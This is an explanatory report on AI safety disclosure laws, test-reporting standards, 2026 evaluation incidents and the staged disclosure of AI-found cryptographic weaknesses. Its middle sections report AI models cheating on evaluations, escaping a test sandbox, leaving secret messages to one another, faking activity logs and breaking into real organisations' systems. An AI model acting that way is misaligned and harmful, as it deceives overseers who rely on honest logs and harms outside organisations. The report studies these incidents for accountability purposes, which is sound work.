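Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The state's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, so a journalist can't request them. From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents.

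According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's final amendments removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure, narrowed the definition of an incident towards actual harm and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. An earlier draft also required annual third-party audits, which the enacted law does not. The committee explained that the audits would start in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

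*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they already have to write. This would restore some of the lost openness with little extra effort.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the redaction rule. Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the same model and adds audits.

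| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Redaction | Developer decides and explains | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer chooses | Quarterly, or as the state agrees | Quarterly, or as the state agrees |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
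| First anonymised incident report due | January 2027 | From January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

New York's fines are higher than California's, at up to $3 million for a repeat violation, but New York may find violations harder to detect. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says California will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether companies comply. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

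In Illinois the auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and a short summary of the findings. The state also gets the redacted version, and the developer may apply the permitted redactions even if the state asks for access to the report, so the auditor could be the only outsider who reads it in full.

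That makes the auditor's role important. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and pays it. The developer may also insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no notes. The audit checks whether the developer met the Act's requirements, including following its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes broader third-party assessments that cover the safety and security practices themselves.

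The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies, according to the Commission, only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to it give the AI Office a full report on each such model from the start, while the public gets at most a summary. Officials there can therefore notice when a summary leaves out a bad result without waiting for a tip-off. Europeans don't necessarily see less than Californians, since anyone can read a system card on a company's website.

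The Code's transparency chapter separately requires companies to produce technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years after a model's release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the chapter recommends but doesn't require publishing this documentation, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

### How to judge a published test report

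A summary of results may be useless even if the law requires it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, but not experiments with human participants or attempts by testers to break a model's safeguards.

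STREAM is a checklist of 28 items, of which at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. A report should explain which threat the test is about and what score would count as worrying or reassuring. It should give a sample question, the number of questions and how they were marked. It should identify the exact model version, any safeguards that were on, and the techniques testers used to get the best performance out of the model. Readers also need the number of runs, the uncertainty and a comparison, preferably with human experts. The developer should explain what evidence would change its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether there was any notable disagreement.

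Some of this information could help an attacker. STREAM proposes that the developer leave out the hazardous detail, show it to an independent body such as AISI, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the omitted detail. SB 53 is less strict because it accepts the developer's own explanation.

The checklist measures the report and not the test. A thoroughly documented bad test would score well.

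*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant items for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 items, so each company could improve considerably by copying the others. None of the three included a sample question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or what evidence would disprove the company's conclusion.

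Missing details can change what a result means:

- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)
- OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.
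- Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers can't tell whether it tests recall of facts or the ability to plan.

Reed and colleagues picked reports that were already among the most detailed, and other companies had published less or nothing, so these scores aren't an industry average. The reports also predate STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard has changed anything. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, though two of them scored most tests independently and the team gave the companies a chance to object.

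A checklist for benchmarks also won't reveal a test that a company never ran. In its review of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but notes that the company concentrated on biological risks and did not evaluate chemical ones.

Safeguards also often mislead readers, because refusals lower a model's test score. When SecureBio, an outside evaluator, compared a pre-release model with others on biology questions, it corrected for refusals because two of the others, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. For example, a model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right has a raw score of 32%, which looks harmless. But a user who gets round the refusals would get correct answers about 80%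 of the time, if the refused questions are no harder than the others.

### Reading a 2026 system card

Published error rates can mislead without their caveats, as OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 shows. The update includes error rates for disallowed content, meaning answers the model should refuse to give. OpenAI tested the model on conversations based on difficult examples from real use, because its older tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average use.

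This candour is useful and meets STREAM's request to explain what a test measures. The comparison with earlier models needs more care, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which can make a later model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of conversations. If a tester keeps only the conversations that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. The effect disappears if both models are newer than the test, so readers need to know when OpenAI chose the conversations and which models it used to choose them.

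OpenAI also took its figures for older models from their latest versions, and it warns that these figures may differ slightly from those it published at launch. This makes the comparison more current but harder to check against earlier cards, a problem OpenAI could solve by printing both figures.

Descriptions of GPT-5.6's behavior were more revealing than its scores. METR tested a version called GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that the results depended on how the testers treated the cheating. On 5 July, the newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) quoted METR as saying that it didn't consider any of its numbers "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. It also quoted OpenAI's own system card, which described the model as "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals". About two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test.

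A summary that satisfied SB 53 could have included METR's numbers but left out its warning, unless a court found the omission misleading. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, which briefly mentions METR's "external testing", is a milder example of this kind of omission.

### Models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests from an outside contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

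| Tester | When it happened | When the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June to July 2026 | 21 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 4 August | AISI |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | September | Anthropic |

Nobody at Anthropic knew about its incidents until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to search its records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the search and halted its hacking tests on 23 July, then identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the two affected organisations it could reach; the third heard later. Neither of the two had noticed anything, although in one incident a model had got into a database with several hundred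 rows of real data.

The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some records. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, then seven months old, while gathering files for an independent review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model, but its system cards couldn't report the break-ins because nobody had noticed them yet.

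AISI, which had allowed internet access in its tests on purpose, took only about a week to tell the public about its own incident.

### Which laws applied

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The reason is the law's four-part definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the parts require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in at a software company meets none of them.

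The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's case comes close to meeting this description. Mission Local reported that METR found the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could argue that the risk of catastrophe hadn't increased enough. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because a hacking test isn't designed to provoke fake logs. Lawmakers told Mission Local that it was unclear whether AI companies were complying with the law.

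Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so the fourth part probably doesn't cover them. Anthropic's disclosures look voluntary under SB 53.

New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so the incidents weren't reportable there either, and the two states' 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. California's first anonymised report, due in January 2027, could easily contain no incidents, after a year in which AI models under test repeatedly attacked real targets. None of the three laws requires transparency reports to cover harm during testing either. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model, and the company won't have to publish a transparency report for that model unless it releases it.

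Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. SB 1047 was a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed it but have since called for strengthening SB 53.

In Europe, the Commission's enforcement powers began three days after Anthropic's first disclosure. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web summarised. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. In the US Congress, Representative Khanna's August questions were about CAISI's unpublished assessments, whereas the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in the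 companies' own tests.

### Marketing, or a record for later?

Critics argue that developers' reports turn into selective marketing. The company chooses the tests, comparisons and wording, and McCaslin and colleagues list ways this can mislead, such as testing a model only with its safeguards on or comparing it with a competitor's outdated score. The critics' worst precedents come from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and readers could not tell from its published figures.

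Anthropic's July post gives the critics some support. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. It was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real, and it listed several differences between its case and OpenAI's. In September it withdrew much of this. It now thinks the models were biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation and were reckless in pursuing their task. When it reran the newest model from points partway through the incident, the model usually kept attacking, so it may originally have stopped by chance. Anthropic also admitted that it should have avoided strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

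Anthropic may have been sincere in its July account. It wanted to disclose quickly, and it warned that three incidents were too few to support firm conclusions. But a company under pressure is likely to think first of the explanation that favors it, and a reader in August had no way to correct that explanation.

The reply to the critics is that a published statement can be checked later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because written reports leave a record that regulators can use if the claims turn out to be wrong. The September correction fits this argument well. Anthropic had kept its records, and it found the fourth incident because it was preparing them for outside reviewers, who had not yet started.

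However, that review came from a voluntary agreement, and SB 53 would not have secured the same evidence. Its five-year rule covers information that a company removes from a published document, and the records that revealed the January incident had never been in one. From 2028, an Illinois auditor will have a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but only if they still exist.

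The critics therefore have the better case under the California and New York laws, where a misleading summary is likely to go uncorrected unless an employee speaks up. Their case is weaker in Illinois and the EU, where someone outside the company is supposed to see the full text. California could narrow this difference by requiring developers to keep the raw records of their catastrophic-risk tests for the same five years and to list every such test in the transparency report, including tests whose results they leave out. Developers would not have to publish anything more dangerous than they do now.

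## Disclosing a dangerous finding in stages

The state laws on AI safety reports leave a developer mostly free to decide whom to warn first when it finds something dangerous. The established practice in software security is to first tell the people who can fix the problem, and tell everyone else later. How well this works for AI depends on whether anyone can fix the problem and who decides when to tell everyone else.

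### How software flaws become public

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that would let an attacker take over a user's computer. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher reports it privately to the browser's maker and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maker sends users a patch, and then the researcher publishes the details. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher usually publishes anyway, so that users can at least switch to another browser.

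The maker pays to repair a flaw, but its users bear most of the risk until the repair is done. A maker that expects the flaw to stay secret can therefore put off the repair, and the disclosure deadline makes that delay embarrassing.

There is some evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) examines how long companies took to patch known flaws. At any given time, a company that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. The study measured the effect of actual disclosure, whereas a deadline works through the threat of it, so a deadline's effect could be larger or smaller.

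Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. According to its *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), companies fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021, or 93%. Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The figures show that most companies can meet a 90-day deadline. There was no comparison group without a deadline, however, so companies may have become faster for other reasons.

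Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, so the danger continues after the patch is released. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a company patched a previously secret flaw, and then gradually declined. Users who hadn't installed the patch were more exposed than before. For this reason, Project Zero now normally waits another 30 days after a timely patch before it publishes the details.

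In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement names the company it told and the affected product, and says when the deadline expires, but contains no technical details. It works like an entry in a trial registry, because outsiders can see that a repair is due without learning how to exploit the flaw.

Coordinated disclosure needs an identifiable owner to receive the report, a fix the owner can make, and a date after which the researcher will publish. Dangerous findings about AI often lack at least one of these.

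### The H5N1 papers: nothing to patch

A dispute over bird flu research shows what can happen when a finding reveals a problem that has no fix and that no one is responsible for fixing. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person.

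In December 2011 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity urged *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two papers but leave out the methods. Officials wanted to give the full details only to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. But no system existed for choosing those scientists or sharing the papers with them across borders. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

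The board changed its position in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the risks and benefits. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It concluded that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse and that the findings could help countries monitor the virus. Both papers came out by the end of June.

A delay of 90 days would not have made this finding safe, because nobody could give the world's population immunity to H5N1 by a deadline. Waiting still helped somewhat, because it gave the authors time to clarify their results and officials time to write new rules for such research. But the board effectively had to choose between releasing the methods and withholding them indefinitely. The original plan to share them with selected scientists failed partly because nobody had arranged beforehand how to do it.

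The research was also already partly public when the board met, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011. Other scientists knew that such a virus was possible, so the board could limit only the spread of the methods.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a capability and the flaws it finds

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had to decide how to disclose both the software flaws the model had found and the model's ability to find and exploit such flaws on its own. Anthropic could report each flaw privately to the software's owner, wait for a patch, and then publish the details. It could not patch the ability in the same way, because it controlled only its own model and other developers were likely to build similar ones.

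Anthropic dealt with the second problem by announcing the ability immediately and limiting access to the model. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software. This gave defenders a head start, but the announcement also created an information hazard, since attackers and rival developers learned that such a model was possible.

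In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. A software company that received a report in late April would still have been within the usual 90 days. Some repairs may therefore have been unfinished, which made Fable 5's cyber safeguards important.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. It planned a broad release but at first limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

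Outsiders could confirm only part of what Anthropic had announced. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

An outside tester can measure exploitation by giving several models the same known flaws, and AISI and CAISI both published scores for Mythos Preview on tests of its ability to carry out attacks. It is much harder to measure how well a model finds unknown flaws. A list of repaired flaws shows that the model found something, but outsiders also need to know how much computing and human checking went into the search, how many reports were false alarms, and what older models would have found in the same programs. Publishing the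 details of each flaw after its repair doesn't answer those questions. Anthropic could answer them with aggregate figures, without identifying any unrepaired flaw.

Mythos Preview also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July, Anthropic published an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. It published both because neither affected any system in use. The company faced a harder choice later that year, when its models found a weakness in encryption people were using.

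### Two cryptography disclosures in one week

Most encryption on the internet relies at some point on RSA or elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one, but governments are already replacing these methods with "post-quantum" standards. The main American ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are grids in many dimensions.

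On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately shared new results about lattices with several outside cryptographers. The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Anthropic also told the US government. Two weeks later it published four papers in full, and the panel released its assessment the same day.

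CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new quantum attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. But the panel expected the attack to be improved, and it wanted researchers to find out whether an improved version could ever threaten real systems.

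The other disclosure began on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, an article in The Record, that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

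Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers three days later. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

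| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in encryption now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Told privately | Several outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government, which told Britain |
| First official public information | Full papers, 30 November | A notice that discoveries existed, 2 December |
| Affected algorithms | Named | Withheld |
| Method | Published | Withheld |
| Who can check the work | Anyone with the expertise | People the companies or governments admit |
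| Date for publishing the rest | Not needed | None announced |

Anthropic published the lattice results partly because they were harmless in practice, so the calmer reaction to them doesn't prove that openness keeps people calm. Readers can still compare what each disclosure let people do.

### What users could do

Users of lattice encryption had specific advice within a day. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics. On 1 December the security firm Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), with separate advice for organisations that already used the standards and those that planned to. Two days later NIST (2026), which sets the standards, announced that it had assessed the results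 and remained confident in the standards.

After the other disclosure, users learned that they should move faster, but not which systems to move first. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods without stating that anyone had broken them. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called the NSA's guidelines "not very clear". NIST's statement didn't name the affected algorithms either.

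Experts guessed at the missing details and reached different conclusions. On the day of the warning, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might be fine for a while. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both were affected. Shostack reported that Prince then backed away from his strongest warning and told people to follow the NSA. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reported that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

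These differences matter to anyone with a limited budget. Suppose a hospital protects its patient records with RSA and its remote access with elliptic curves. It should replace the cryptography for remote access first if Valsorda is right, but it has to hurry with both if Prince is right. Soghoian warned that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can bring down important systems.

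The official dates didn't make clear how urgent the problem was. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its 2030 target for the highest-priority systems, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. A hospital administrator couldn't tell whether the companies knew of a reason to move faster or just had more engineers and more to lose.

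Many people didn't need more detail than "keep your devices updated", though. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that about 70% of British internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption and that automatic updates would protect most members of the public. The missing names matter most to organisations that run their own older systems.

### Rumours and markets

The lattice results leaked before publication too. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, some falsely claiming that someone had broken RSA, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday it published the papers. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) linked the rise to investors' belief that the discovery was much more alarming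 than it was.

The two weeks of private review therefore did some harm, but they ended when the papers came out and anyone could see that they didn't concern RSA. The announcement on 2 December started new rumours, and no publication followed that could end them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, also reported a rise in cybersecurity shares, while the mixed messages left even experts unsure how serious the threat was.

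Secrecy can't be blamed for the whole drop, because full disclosure could have caused a larger one if the weakness really does affect Bitcoin. But some people at the companies and agencies knew which algorithms were affected while investors were guessing, and that knowledge would have been worth a lot of money. There is no public evidence that anyone traded on it. The risk of such trading grows with the number of people who share the secret and the time they keep it.

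### Who may check the work

Outsiders could check the lattice attack, even though the quantum computer needed to run it doesn't exist, because Anthropic had published the mathematics along with computer-verified proofs. CIRG used AI models to improve the attack and then estimated the resources it would need. It couldn't have done this with only a summary.

Anthropic also disclosed its failures, telling the panel that it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on "unstructured" lattices, which are less efficient but may be safer. The panel treated this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, cryptographers can't tell whether a system survived a serious attack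 or was never attacked.

The only outside confirmation of the withheld weaknesses comes from the British government. Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He referred them to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. His confirmation is useful evidence because British officials had little reason to vouch for an American discovery they doubted. But it is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the work or accepted the American assessment.

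Independent experts have had less to say. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access if they spoke. The US government may restrict the research itself. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant findings. The story relies on two anonymous sources, and it isn't known whether the rules would be compulsory.

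OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role and called code-breaking a "huge national security issue". He has a point, because a company shouldn't decide alone when to release something that could expose other people's secrets. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research anyway. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

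The NSA also has a conflict of interest that ordinary coordinated disclosure mostly avoids. A browser's maker has good reason to want flaws in its browser repaired. The NSA protects American networks, but it is also the country's main code-breaking agency, so it may have a use for weaknesses in other countries' encryption. In this case it did push for repairs, and quickly by government standards. If a rule gave the NSA the first look at every finding, someone else would still need to check that it passed the findings on.

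### How long a secret can last

The encryption weaknesses have a repair, unlike the H5N1 findings, but no single owner can make it.

| Finding | Who can fix it | How | When the details come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a browser | The browser's maker | A patch | Usually after 90 days, or 30 days after a patch |
| H5N1 research | Nobody | No repair | Undecided at first, then in full |
| Flaws found by Mythos Preview | Each program's maintainers | A patch | After the repair |
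| Weaknesses in encryption now in use | Everyone who runs an affected system | Replacing the encryption | No date |

A fixed 90-day period would be too short for the last row, since many organisations need years to replace their encryption. An open-ended delay is also risky, because someone else may find the same weakness. If an adversary has a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance of discovery is 26% after six months and 46% after a year. At 20% a month, it is 74% after six months. Nobody knows the real rate, but two companies separately found weaknesses within a short time. Even if the weaknesses were different, this suggests that the rate isn't tiny.

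A source in the Geo News story mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had paused its work by October, so on that estimate a Chinese developer could reach the same ability in early 2027, before the two American companies finish replacing their own encryption. This timing is rough because a developer with an equally capable model might not make the same discovery, and a rival might look in a different place or might already have looked.

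The delay also exposes data that can't be protected later. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt it when they can, so an organisation that waits a year to replace a weak encryption method exposes another year of messages.

The case for withholding the method is therefore stronger than the case for withholding the name of the affected algorithm. Publishing the method would help attackers, and most users could do little with it. Publishing the name would help users decide what to replace first. Official confirmation would also tell attackers where to look, but Valsorda's inference was public within hours, and a skilled attacker could draw the same inference from the NSA's guidance. Withholding the name probably does more harm than good, though people who know the details might disagree for a reason they can't reveal, for instance if the public guesses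 are wrong.

### Proving later what someone knew

Secrecy is easier to accept if the public can eventually find out what the companies and the government knew, and when. Several tools can help the public find this out.

The oldest method is a dated, sealed deposit. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes from researchers since the eighteenth century. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent it a manuscript on random processes. He died that June. The envelope was opened in 2000 and proved that he had anticipated important work that others published years later. But nobody could use his results for those 60 years, because no date had been set for opening the envelope.

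A deposit proves that a document existed by a certain day and hasn't changed since, as long as the custodian is honest. The document could still be wrong or incomplete, and its author could have deposited others.

A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose without requiring trust in a custodian. The author publishes a fingerprint of the document, as an AI test register could do for a sealed test plan. If the document is very short, such as the name of an algorithm, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of every likely name and see which one matched. To prevent this, the author adds a long string of random characters before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the string along with the document.

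Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. If each had published a fingerprint of its finding when it reported to the government, it could later have proved that it had the finding by then. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which Soghoian considers the underlying question. It also wouldn't show that the companies had reported promptly, since they could have waited before making it. Outsiders would also have to trust that the company knew of no secret weakness in the method used to make the fingerprint, because that method relies on cryptography too.

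Unlike these two tools, review by cleared outsiders can establish whether a finding is correct. A panel like CIRG could read the secret results under security clearance and publish a short statement on whether the mathematics is correct and whether the official advice fits the threat. Readers would then depend on the reviewers' judgement and on what officials chose to show the reviewers. After the H5N1 votes, Michael Osterholm, a board member who had opposed the decision, complained that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce that outcome. In their statement, reviewers should therefore report what they saw, how long they had and whether any of them disagreed.

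An automatic release date prevents officials from keeping a result secret by doing nothing. To delay release, they have to ask for an extension and give a reason, preferably to someone who didn't make the original decision. The date proves nothing about the finding itself. If it is set too early, the release could expose people who haven't yet replaced their encryption, so it makes sense to release the name of the algorithm first and the method much later.

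The holder of a secret might ignore the release date. One protection is to encrypt the document and split the key among five custodians, such as two universities, a court, a standards body and a foreign agency, so that any three can open it together. No two custodians can then release it early or block its release. The release is only partly automatic, because three custodians still have to do what they promised.

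Even that arrangement can fail if the government classifies the finding. American custodians could break the law by opening the document on the agreed date, and foreign custodians might never receive a share of the key. The classification order itself would then need to include the release date, and someone outside the NSA would need to decide whether to extend it.
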